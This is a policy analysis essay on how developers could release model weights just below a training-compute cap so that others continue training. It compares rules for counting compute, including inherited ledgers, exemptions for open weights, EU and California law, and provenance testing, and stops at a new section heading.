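# Releasing Model Weights Just Below a Training-Compute Cap So That Others Can Continue Training

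## How the tactic works and what a training-compute cap counts

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much arithmetic a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence model. Training a modern model means adjusting billions of numerical parameters, known as weights, and each adjustment takes a measurable number of additions and multiplications. Engineers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total over all of its training. A developer could stop training just below the cap, publish the weights, and let others continue. Nobody would individually exceed the cap, but the model's total training compute could.

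Training usually comes in stages. In pre-training, the developer first sets the weights by having the model learn general patterns from very large amounts of data. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts those weights on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples so that the model follows instructions or does a particular job well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to favor whatever earns a high score. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that pre-training and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations but differ in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. Any of this work can start from weights that somebody else produced, in which case it counts as "continued training".

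### Why regulators count operations

Regulators count operations as a proxy for what a model can do, because the two tend to rise together. Scaling laws describe the regular relations between a model's inputs and its performance. Pistillo and Villalobos use a simple one from a 2022 study of the Chinchilla model, in which test loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) varies as C^−0.15, where C is the training compute. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by about 10 percent. A lower loss does not show exactly how much any particular skill improves, but the relation is regular enough for a regulator to sort models into rough classes by compute without testing each one.

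Compute also has practical advantages. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, list several, taken from earlier work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler: compute correlates with capabilities and risks, is quantifiable, is known early in a model's life, and can be verified by outsiders. Early availability matters most for a ban, which has to apply before the model exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say they would prefer to limit training by the resulting system's capabilities, but use compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training.

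Verification is plausible because few organizations could perform 10^26 FLOP unnoticed. Scher and colleagues rate one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, at 990 trillion operations a second in a common low-precision format. At that speed, one chip would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand chips would need about four months.

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capability. Pistillo and Villalobos describe developers training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which saves compute, and they estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to run a model can substitute for roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. Releasing weights just below a cap relies on neither method, because it is ordinary training done in two stages.

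### Caps and thresholds

A developer that exceeds a compute threshold may keep training but takes on duties, such as testing the model or reporting to an authority. Training beyond a compute cap is illegal. A cap therefore creates a stronger temptation to split the work, because the developer has no lawful way to build the larger model, whereas staying below a threshold only spares it some tests and paperwork.

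Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, mitigate serious risks and track incidents. The European Commission can change this threshold. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that used the same threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

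As far as the public record of late 2026 shows, training-compute caps exist only as proposals. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, drafted theirs as a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in the US Congress in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is still pending. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The bill would temporarily bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning such a system, until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. Its permanent ban, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The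 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is based on what a system can do.

The law on this point did not change in the last months of 2026, although Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause on advanced AI development to top the party's agenda "on day 1." Both versions of the bill were then in committee. At the start of December, the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto them. According to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, and 290 in the House, where they will hold at least 250.

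Some plans that the press discusses alongside training-compute caps do not cap a model's training. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 has no legal force, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The "pacing" that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has called for is not a moratorium, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company cut the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research, from 66 to 20 percent in their example. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, researchers call for a halt to production of the chips that can train frontier models. Neither of the last two plans keeps a running total of each model's training compute, so a developer would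 have no threshold to stop just below.

### The tactic step by step

Suppose a law caps training compute at 10^26 FLOP. Developer A, the releaser, plans and completes a run of 9.5×10^25 FLOP, then publishes the weights. Company B, the continuer, downloads them and uses 5×10^25 FLOP of its own compute to train the model further. B might pre-train the model on more text or use reinforcement learning to train it on programming problems, and the compute count is the same either way.

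| | FLOP | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Releaser A | 9.5×10^25 | 95% |
| Continuer B | 5×10^25 | 50% |
| Lineage total | 1.45×10^26 | 145% |

A lineage is a model together with the earlier models whose weights it was built from. Here the lineage's total training compute is 45 percent over the cap, although neither A nor B has exceeded the cap on its own.

The tactic saves no compute, since one company doing all the training in a single run would also have used 1.45×10^26 FLOP. Here the compute is split between two parties, and each party's share is legal. If B publishes its version and a company C adds another 9×10^25 FLOP, the total for the model's lineage reaches 2.35×10^26. In general, if each of n parties stays under a cap K, the lineage's total can come close to n × K.

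A does not need to go near the cap, since 7.5×10^25 operations from A and 7×10^25 from B would give the same total. Stopping just below the cap gives the next party the most advanced starting point that A can lawfully build and leaves that party the least computation to pay for. Under the scaling relation above, B's additional training would cut the model's test loss by about 6 percent, provided that B's operations are as effective as they would have been in one long run.

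Pistillo and Villalobos describe a version with a single company. A developer has a model below a regulatory threshold and wants a stronger one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer trains the old one further. The added compute is below the threshold, but the total is above it. Pistillo and Villalobos want the law to separate legitimate fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining." Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, whereas B's addition is about 53 percent of all the compute A used.

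Once A publishes its weights, a B that A has never met can continue the training. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off its users. People who download open weights can run the model, retrain it and pass on copies, and A has no way to recall those copies if it changes its mind or a regulator orders it to. Scher and colleagues consider it settled that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using the many models already released, but they think governments could stop large modifications. B's share of the work would occupy ten thousand H100s for about two months at full speed, and an operation of that size is much easier to find than a file on a hard drive. After A publishes, any remaining control over the lineage therefore has to act on continuers like B.

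### What the number attaches to

Whether A and B have broken the law depends on what the cap counts. If it applies to each training run separately, both runs are legal, and A could do both itself without B.

If the cap applies to each model, the result is less certain. The AI Act's threshold, for example, refers to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. According to one of the Act's recitals, this includes activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A cap with the same wording would seem to catch B's model, at 1.45×10^26. But B could argue that the two are separate models, or that A had already deployed its model by publishing it.

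The cap could also apply to each developer. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute that a developer expends on a project, including discarded branches of development and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs feed the final one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended leaving out discarded branches, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. A strict count prevents A from leaving some of its own work out of its total, but by itself it does not stop B, a separate developer whose own total is lawful, from continuing the training. In the example, 9.5×10^25 and 5×10^25 are the totals of whatever compute the rule counts.

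### Three versions of the tactic

In a planned handover, A arranges in advance for an affiliate or business partner to continue the training, and publishes the weights so that the partner looks like any other member of the public. Casper and colleagues anticipate this by defining a developer to include several legal entities in formal partnership. This would stop companies that have a contract with each other from dividing the work "via open-weight checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights). The definition would presumably not cover an informal understanding.

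In a hopeful release, A has no arrangement with anyone. It stops training at 9.5×10^25 and publishes the weights because it expects that someone will want to continue training, and it may choose what else to publish with that in mind.

In an ordinary release, A publishes the weights for reasons such as winning users or helping researchers, and B happens to continue training the model. People often modify open models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024.

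All three versions produce the same model and use the same 1.45×10^26 operations of training compute. Stopping at 95 percent of the cap is also weak evidence of A's purpose, because any developer who wants the strongest lawful model will stop about there. A regulator who wants to punish only the planned handover needs evidence of a link between the developers, such as a contract, a payment or shared ownership. A release made in the hope that others will continue training is even harder to distinguish from an ordinary one, because the only difference is what A hoped for.

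Four main proposals address the tactic. Under an inherited ledger, A's 9.5×10^25 FLOP would count toward B's total, so B could add only 5×10^24 before reaching the cap. Under an exemption for published weights, an unrelated developer would start from zero, while the releaser and its partners would still have to count the earlier compute. Under a modification limit, regulators would restrict how much compute B adds, either to a fixed number of FLOP or to a share of the original training compute. Under a capability trigger, they would apply the rules based on what B's model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it.

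## Charging the original developer's compute to whoever continues the training

Under an inherited ledger, the compute that earlier developers used to train a model counts toward the total of whoever continues its training. B could then add only 5×10^24 FLOP to A's weights before reaching the cap, a tenth of the 5×10^25 it had planned. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed could do that much training in about six days, while the full plan would take two months. By the scaling relation that Pistillo and Villalobos use, B would lower the model's test loss by about 0.8 percent, instead of 6 percent under the full plan.

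### Why the count should follow the weights

A cap is meant to keep certain finished models from existing. Any danger from such a model comes from its weights, which are the product of all the compute used to train them, no matter who paid for it. A and B together could in principle produce the same weights as one company that illegally trained a model in a single run of 1.45×10^26 FLOP. The cap would then limit each company's training without preventing the model from being built.

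In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler recommend compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny. Even a rough filter must include all the compute used to train a model. If regulators recorded B's model at only the 5×10^25 FLOP that B added, they would class it below A's, although B's model is A's model with more training.

Charging A's compute to B also makes A's motives irrelevant. B has the same allowance of 5×10^24 whether A planned the handover, hoped someone would continue the training, or simply released the weights, so a regulator need not find a contract or guess A's intentions. The lineage also stays within the cap however many developers take part, because if B uses its whole allowance, the next company gets none. The duty falls on B, which has not started training yet, whereas A can no longer recall its weights.

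### Dalrymple's proposal to count the whole causal history

David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed a very broad version of this rule in his 2023 post *Compute Thresholds*, which is listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page. He wanted to reduce the risk of a "lab leak", an accident with a dangerous model during its training.

He proposes two limits. Above a "Frontier threshold", government or international inspectors would watch the run, test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points and have the power to pause training. Above a "Horizon threshold", which is in effect a compute cap, the run would be illegal unless a supermajority of an expert board found the developer's safety case convincing and every country that had signed up to the rules agreed.

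Both limits apply to the size of a run's "compute graph", meaning all the calculations that feed into the result. Dalrymple would trace these back to before September 2021. The total includes the compute behind any base model that the developer is fine-tuning, any model that may have generated some of the training data, and whatever went into those models. If run Z fine-tunes model Y, and Y was a fine-tuned version of model X, the compute behind both X and Y counts toward Z's limit. B's run would therefore start at 9.5×10^25 FLOP or more.

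Dalrymple adds a safe harbor that limits how far back a developer must trace. The developer can stop if every number that enters the run is either random, as a new model's weights usually are before training, or part of data that provably existed before September 2021. Dalrymple presumably chose that date to exclude text written by large language models, which was rare before then.

B is outside the safe harbor because it starts from A's weights. A started from random weights but might be outside it too. If A trained on recent web pages, some of that text came from chatbots, and A would have to add the compute behind those chatbots to its own. Five such chatbots at 2×10^25 FLOP each would use up the whole cap before A did any training. The rule for data is much harsher than the rule for weights, and a legislature could adopt only the rule for weights.

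Dalrymple would also raise the thresholds slightly every day on a fixed schedule, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause, and lower them quickly when researchers found ways to get more out of the same compute. B's allowance would grow while B waited, but would disappear if the cap fell below A's 9.5×10^25.

### How EU and California law treat an earlier developer's compute

The EU and California have thresholds rather than caps, but these raise the same question of whose compute to count. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the example's numbers have to be divided by ten, with A using 9.5×10^24 FLOP and B adding 5×10^24.

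Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should, as a general rule, count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities." Developers who merge existing weights or start from them must include the compute that went into those weights. B starts from A's weights, so B's model would reach 1.45×10^25 and exceed the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

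The Commission is less clear about cases where the company continuing the training has no connection to the original developer. Any further work by A or on A's behalf belongs to the same model, even after release. When another company, B, modifies the model, "different considerations apply". These mostly concern whether B counts as a provider, which depends on how much compute B adds relative to A's run. If A's model had already exceeded the threshold and B counts as a provider, the Commission presumes that B's version has high-impact capabilities too. It does not explicitly address the case where A stopped just below the threshold. The rule on starting weights seems to cover that case, since it makes no exception for weights from another company. But B could argue that the Commission wrote that rule for a provider's own models and meant the separate rules on modification to apply to companies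 like B.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the most advanced AI developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of the law. The enacted text, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count must include "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model."

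The legislature did not specify whose original run it meant. If the phrase covers A's run, B's model totals 1.45×10^26 and is a frontier model. This may have no effect, because the duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to meet the same threshold. B used only 5×10^25. On a plain reading, neither A nor B is a frontier developer, so nobody owes a transparency report on the model even though it exceeds the threshold. A prosecutor could argue that the threshold's counting rule adds A's run to B's own total, but the words "the person has used" weigh against that reading.

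The phrase "the developer applies" leaves another gap when more than one company continues the training. Suppose B trains A's weights for another 4×10^24 operations, and C then trains B's version for 4×10^24 more, bringing the total to 1.03×10^26. Under a literal reading of the definition, C counts A's original run and C's own modifications but not B's, for a total of 9.9×10^25.

SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is a large one, but its definition of a frontier developer has no similar rule for compute, which leaves room for A to pass its model to a subsidiary for further training. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. If A's compute were charged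 to whoever continues the training, both would depend on what A discloses.

### Merged models

The simplest way to merge two models with the same structure is to average their corresponding weights. For models with a trillion weights each, this takes about two trillion operations, which one H100 could in theory finish in a few thousandths of a second. There are two ways to calculate the merged model's training compute.

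Suppose two continuers each add 4×10^24 FLOP to A's weights, so that each has a model at 9.9×10^25, and somebody averages the two.

| | Adding the two models' totals | Counting each operation once |
|---|---|---|
| A's original run | 2 × 9.5×10^25 | 9.5×10^25 |
| First continuer | 4×10^24 | 4×10^24 |
| Second continuer | 4×10^24 | 4×10^24 |
| Merged model | 1.98×10^26 | 1.03×10^26 |

Adding the totals gives L(m) = c(m) + the sum of L(p) over all parents p, where L(m) is model m's ledger and c(m) is the compute that its own developer added. This charges A's run once for every path from A to the merged model. To count each operation once, a regulator would add up the compute of every distinct training run in the ancestry.

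Both methods put this merged model over the cap, by 98 percent if the totals are added and by 3 percent if A's run is counted once, even though each continuer obeyed the law and the merger itself involved almost no training. The methods disagree when the additions are smaller. If ten continuers each added 4×10^23 and somebody averaged the ten results, counting A's run once would give 9.9×10^25, which is legal. Adding the totals would give 9.54×10^26, more than nine times the cap, although all the training behind the model used less compute than one lawful run may use. Counting A's run ten times doesn't help measure the merged model's abilities, because A did that run only once.

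Dalrymple's proposal probably calls for counting a shared ancestor's compute once, since he measures the size of a graph and each calculation appears in a graph only once. But he also asks developers to "recursively aggregate" all inputs, and a developer could easily do this by adding up the parents' totals, which would count the shared ancestor more than once. The European Commission requires developers to include the compute behind merged weights but does not address shared ancestors. Its general rule, to count the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, fits better with counting once.

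Counting the shared compute only once requires better records. If the two continuers publish only their totals, 9.9×10^25 each, whoever merges the models cannot tell that most of the compute is the same. Each published model would need a list of the runs behind it, with an identifier and a compute figure for each. Casper and colleagues propose a similar auditable report, in which a developer lists each activity, its compute and any open resources it used.

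### Models trained on another model's outputs

B could also build on A's model without using its weights, by training a new model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and the existing model is called the parent or teacher. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers need not count the compute used to train the parent, but they must count the compute they use to generate non-public training data, including outputs they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate public data doesn't count, because such data may be indistinguishable from other data on the web.

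B could therefore use 9×10^25 FLOP to train a new model largely on text from A's model, and B's total would include none of A's compute. A could help by publishing a large collection of outputs along with its weights. This costs B far more than continuing from A's weights, since B has to pay for a whole training run. Under Dalrymple's rule, the same model would count as 1.85×10^26 FLOP or more.

Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole" and doubt that accounting standards can be very effective unless they close it. They credited the Commission's earlier draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version explicitly lets developers leave them out.

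There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Without it, a developer who spent 10^23 FLOP training a phone-sized model on A's outputs would have to record 9.51×10^25 FLOP, which would put a fairly weak model close to the cap. Unlike weights, outputs pass on only some of what the earlier training achieved, and there is no agreed way to measure how much. The exclusion gives more sensible figures for small models but makes the figures for large models less reliable.

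### When the original figure is wrong or missing

B needs to know how much compute A used to work out its own allowance. The Commission lets providers choose their own method of estimating compute, as long as, in their best judgment, the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If A reports 9.5×10^25, the true total could be anywhere from 6.65×10^25 to 1.235×10^26. The margin of 2.85×10^25 is nearly six times the 5×10^24 gap between A's reported figure and the cap. If the true total is at the low end of the range, B could lawfully add 3.35×10^25, but if it is at the high end, A has already broken the law.

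Outsiders cannot easily correct the figure. For many large language models, the Commission approximates training compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. Anyone with the published file can count the parameters, but the file doesn't show how many tokens the model was trained on. A model with a trillion parameters would come out at 9.6×10^25 with 16 trillion tokens and at 1.2×10^26 with 20 trillion. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

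A may also have reasons to misreport its compute. Understating the total keeps A within the law and leaves others more room to continue training. Overstating it could help A if it sells access to its own version and doesn't want rivals built on the same weights. If A claimed 9.99×10^25, everyone else could add only 10^23, which ten thousand H100s would use up in less than three hours.

Developers would also have to agree on a unit of compute. Dalrymple weights operations by their numerical precision, counting a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2 standard FLOP and a 4-bit one as 0.7, whereas the Commission counts all operations equally. If A's 9.5×10^25 operations were all 16-bit multiplications, they would come to 1.14×10^26 standard FLOP under Dalrymple's weighting, which is over the cap.

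These problems are less severe for a cap than the 30 percent margin suggests. The Commission chose that margin partly because providers have to estimate compute before training finishes, whereas an inherited figure describes a finished run, which should have logs. A government that enforced a cap would also have inspectors watching any run that came close to it, and under Dalrymple's scheme they would start watching at the lower threshold. The figures that matter most to developers continuing the training would therefore be the easiest to check. Errors in the records of small, old ancestor models hardly change a total near 10^26.

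The regulator has to decide who bears any remaining error. It could let B rely in good faith on A's published figure and punish A for a false one. It could also make B multiply the inherited figure by 1.3 as a safety margin. B could then add nothing to A's model, and A would have to stop below about 7.7×10^25 to leave B any room. When A publishes no figure, the regulator could presume that the weights are already at the cap, which would give developers who want others to build on their work a reason to publish one.

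### When the continuer hides the parent

In March 2026 the coding-software company Cursor released a model called Composer 2. After users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorized commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. If a compute cap had been in force and Cursor had reported only its own training, it would have omitted about a quarter of the total compute, and regulators would have learned of the omission from users.

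Since 2025, researchers have published several methods for testing whether one model descends from another. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares the weights directly. Training produces a similar pattern in the layers of any model with the common "residual" design, related or not, so the method removes that pattern and compares what is left. On small networks and versions of GPT-2, the resulting score ranked every related pair above every unrelated one. The method recognized models that had been fine-tuned, merged with a small add-on, pruned or compressed, and it did not mistake distilled models for descendants. It also correctly classified ten public checkpoints of Llama 2, three related and seven not. Because it needs both sets of weights, in compatible formats, outsiders can't use it on models from a company like Cursor, which keeps its weights on its own servers.

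Other tests use only a model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends many random prompts to the suspect model and checks whether its outputs match the alleged parent's more often than they match those of unrelated models. The test relies on the observation that fine-tuning usually makes only limited changes. B's addition is far larger than ordinary fine-tuning, so the test is least reliable for the continuers that a cap is meant to stop. *Stemma* (2026) warns that signals from particular responses can shift when someone changes the prompts, the deployment or the model itself. Its method sorts each model's outputs into a fixed set of decisions and compares which inputs lead to which decision. The paper reports that this separates related models from unrelated ones more consistently than earlier methods.

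Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, find several gaps in this kind of testing. Existing methods mostly assume a single parent, so they do not handle merged models. They also struggle with distillation between models of different designs, with measuring how much each of several parents contributed, and with developers who deliberately hide a model's origin. Mapping all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Cryptographic proof that a developer trained a model in a particular way is possible in theory, but it currently takes too much computation for large models.

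A regulator that counted A's compute toward B's total would have an easier task than tracing which models on Hugging Face descend from which, because only developers with large clusters can add enough compute to matter, and only a few published models would be close enough to the cap to make good starting points. Comparing two particular models takes little effort. If B denied using A's weights, it would also have to claim that 5×10^25 FLOP from a random start produced a model as strong as one trained with 1.45×10^26, which is unlikely. Better training methods could explain some of the difference, so the mismatch would justify inspecting B's records and weights but would not by itself prove that B used A's weights.

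### What an early release leaves for everyone else

Charging A's compute to whoever continues the training may also do harm even when everyone reports honestly. A's release gives the public a strong model, but companies and universities that had no part in A's decision to stop at 95 percent of the cap could use only the remaining 5 percent to train it further.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes a broader case against restrictions on open models. The open letter, from July 2026, has more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face. They argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own from scratch, which keeps prices down and spreads the benefits of AI. They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers'.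 They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control released models and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want legislators to avoid "premature restrictions" and tie protections to demonstrated harms, and they defend distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique.

The signatories do not discuss compute caps. Charging the original developer's compute to whoever continues the training would not ban open weights, but it would restrict the freedom to build on them, which is most of what the letter defends. Many signatories sell, host or depend on open models, so they have a commercial interest in that freedom, although this does not make their argument wrong. Their concession about tracing supports the worry that developers who continue the training could hide which models they built on.

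The rule would restrict larger projects more. Each round of ordinary fine-tuning uses less than 1 percent of pre-training compute, so at least five rounds in a row would fit into B's 5×10^24 FLOP. More ambitious projects could fit too. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters continued training Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B. The final run for its large model took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, and the team never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. Even if each chip had run at five times the speed of an H100, a generous assumption, the run would have used about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Stricter accounting would also count the earlier experiments.

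Continuers who work in parallel do not compete for the allowance. If a hundred laboratories download A's weights, each can add 5×10^24 to its own copy. They share the allowance only when they build on each other's work. If each new version adds 5×10^23 to the last, the lineage reaches the cap after ten versions, and anyone who wants to continue has to return to an earlier version and give up the later improvements. Merging also uses up the allowance, as the example of the two continuers shows. Open-source projects often work this way, so the burden on them would grow as a model aged.

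The releaser's stopping point determines how much compute others can add before reaching the cap. If A stops at 9×10^25, each continuer can add 10^25, but if A stops at 9.99×10^25, even modest fine-tuning could be illegal. Models already over the cap when the law took effect could not legally be trained further unless the law exempted them. A developer that cares about open research could stop earlier and publish a weaker model with more room for others, but a competitive one has an incentive to train as close to the cap as it can. Casper and colleagues would avoid the problem by not counting the compute used to produce free, openly available resources.

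## Exempting published weights except for the releaser and its partners

Under Casper and colleagues' rule, a developer counts the compute that it uses itself, buys or gains through partners, but not the compute used to make open resources that it gets from others for free. B gets A's weights for free, so it counts only its own 5×10^25 FLOP, half the cap. Two exceptions keep A from using the exemption for its own work. Casper and colleagues wrote about compute thresholds in general and do not recommend what a threshold should trigger, so a cap may rely on the exemption more heavily than they intended.

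### Why open resources would not count

One practical reason given for the exemption is that people who publish models and data often keep poor records, so a developer may be unable to find out how much compute went into what it downloads. That is true of much of what is on a site like Hugging Face, but hardly of A's model, because A has to track its total closely to stop at 95 percent of the cap. Missing records are a good reason to exempt small, old models, but not a model that came close to the cap.

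Their other reason is that open resources are already available to everyone. Once A publishes its weights, anybody with enough hardware can run a model trained with 9.5×10^25 FLOP. Counting that compute toward B's total would treat B as the source of abilities the public already had. On this view, regulators should look at what B adds.

This argument suits a reporting threshold better than a cap. Suppose company D trains a new model from scratch with 5×10^25 FLOP while B adds 5×10^25 to A's model. Both report the same number, but D's model is probably weaker than A's, which anybody can download, while B's is probably stronger than any model one developer may lawfully train alone. If the cap exists to keep models that strong from being built, leaving A's compute out of B's count defeats its purpose.

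The exemption also favors publication over private transfer. If A sold its weights to B, B would have to count A's compute, for a total of 1.45×10^26, but if A published them, B would count none of it. A and B therefore have a reason to choose publication, which nobody can undo.

A regulator would also have to define "free". The European Commission uses a similar definition to decide which open-source models are excused from some of the AI Act's paperwork. The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Research-only licenses do not qualify, nor do licenses that require a separate agreement from companies with many users. If a cap used the same definition, B would lose the exemption if A charged it a license fee, so the two would have to share the proceeds another way.

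### The six-month window and formal partners

Without an exception, A could publish a half-finished model, download its own file and stop counting the earlier training. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators may want to keep counting anything the same developer openly released shortly before it began developing the new model, for example within the previous six months. They do not explain why they chose six months.

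They count formal partners as a single developer, so a partner with a contract to develop the model is in the same position as A. They note that detailed standards would have to cover crowdsourced training, in which many participants contribute computing power to one model, but leave those standards to others.

The window ends when development begins, and their definition of development includes preparing data and testing as well as training. If A publishes in January and starts preparing data for the next stage in April, development began in April, and A's earlier compute counts even if A doesn't train until August. To benefit from the exemption, A would have to do no work on the project for six months. That is hard to police, because AI companies prepare data all the time and A could say the April data was for another model.

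### Four ways to continue A's model

The continuer adds 5×10^25 FLOP in every row below, so the lineage always reaches 1.45×10^26.

| Who continues | Development begins | FLOP counted | Under a cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | two months after release | 1.45×10^26 | illegal |
| A | seven months after release | 5×10^25 | legal |
| Partner with a contract | two months after release | 1.45×10^26 | illegal |
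| Stranger | any time | 5×10^25 | legal |

The seven-month case is a little uncertain. Casper and colleagues exempt resources that a developer gets "from others", and A did not get its own weights from anyone else, so on a strict reading A's compute would always count. But that would make the six-month exception unnecessary, so they presumably meant A's old releases to become exempt eventually. The same reasoning would exempt the contracted partner after seven months.

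A patient developer could repeat the cycle. With ten thousand H100s, a run of 9.5×10^25 FLOP takes a little under four months. Three such runs, with six-month waits between them, would take about 23 months and bring the lineage's total training compute to 2.85×10^26 FLOP.

Waiting shrinks A's advantage, though, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, seven months after A's release, a developer could match A's model from scratch with about 5×10^25 FLOP. If A then added another 5×10^25, its model would be roughly as strong as a new one trained with 10^26, which is about what any developer could lawfully train by then. A would have saved half the compute but gained little in capability. With a second run of 9.5×10^25, A would still be well ahead.

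A longer window would reduce that advantage further. After two years at the same rate, A's weights would be worth only about 10^25 FLOP of new training. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also restricts research on training methods, so methods would improve more slowly and old weights would keep their value for longer.

The window could also be permanent, but then A would be the only company that had to count the compute used to train A's weights when building on them. That may be why Casper and colleagues would let the exception lapse.

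Two rivals could avoid the window without a contract by continuing to train each other's releases. Suppose A and another large developer, E, each publish a model trained with 9.5×10^25 FLOP in the same month. A then continues E's model and E continues A's, each adding 9.5×10^25 FLOP. Both models have a lineage total of 1.9×10^26, but each company counts only 9.5×10^25 because it got its starting weights from another developer.

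A's compute could also return to A through an unaffiliated developer. If B continues training A's model and publishes the result, A can download B's version a month later. The exception for A's own releases does not apply because B released this version, even though most of the compute behind it is A's. To prevent this, a regulator would have to count A's recent compute in every model it went into, which requires a record of every run behind a published model.

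### Acting on the releaser's behalf

A broader rule would cover companies under common control as well as formal partners. Company law usually treats two companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. Under that definition, A could not pass its weights to a subsidiary that had signed no contract. The definition would still not cover a company in which A owned 20 percent, or one that A's former employees had founded with money from A's investors.

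Under the broader test in the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model is a separate "downstream" developer only if it is distinct from the original provider and not acting on the provider's behalf. Any other modification counts as part of the original model, with no six-month window, so A's continuation after seven months would count in full.

Whether B acts on A's behalf depends on the facts of each case. The Commission says that an important factor may be who controls the weights, and gives the example of fine-tuning through an API, which lets customers adjust a model while it stays on the provider's servers. The provider keeps control in that case, which suggests that the provider is the one modifying the model. When A publishes its weights, B and everyone else can have their own copy and do what they like with it, so this factor doesn't distinguish a secret partner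 from a stranger.

Control of the finished model is better evidence of whether B is working for A than control of the starting weights. A regulator could find out who decides when B's version is released, whether A receives a copy before the public does, and who chose the data and the length of the training run. If A makes these decisions, B is working for A regardless of their contracts.

Even so, "on behalf of" describes a contractor better than an ally. Suppose A tells B in advance what it will publish and when. B then pays for its own chips, continues training the model according to its own plan and sells the result under its own name. B is acting for itself, but the two companies have still divided one training run between them. To cover B, a rule would have to depend on what the two companies intended.

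### Splitting cash to avoid a report

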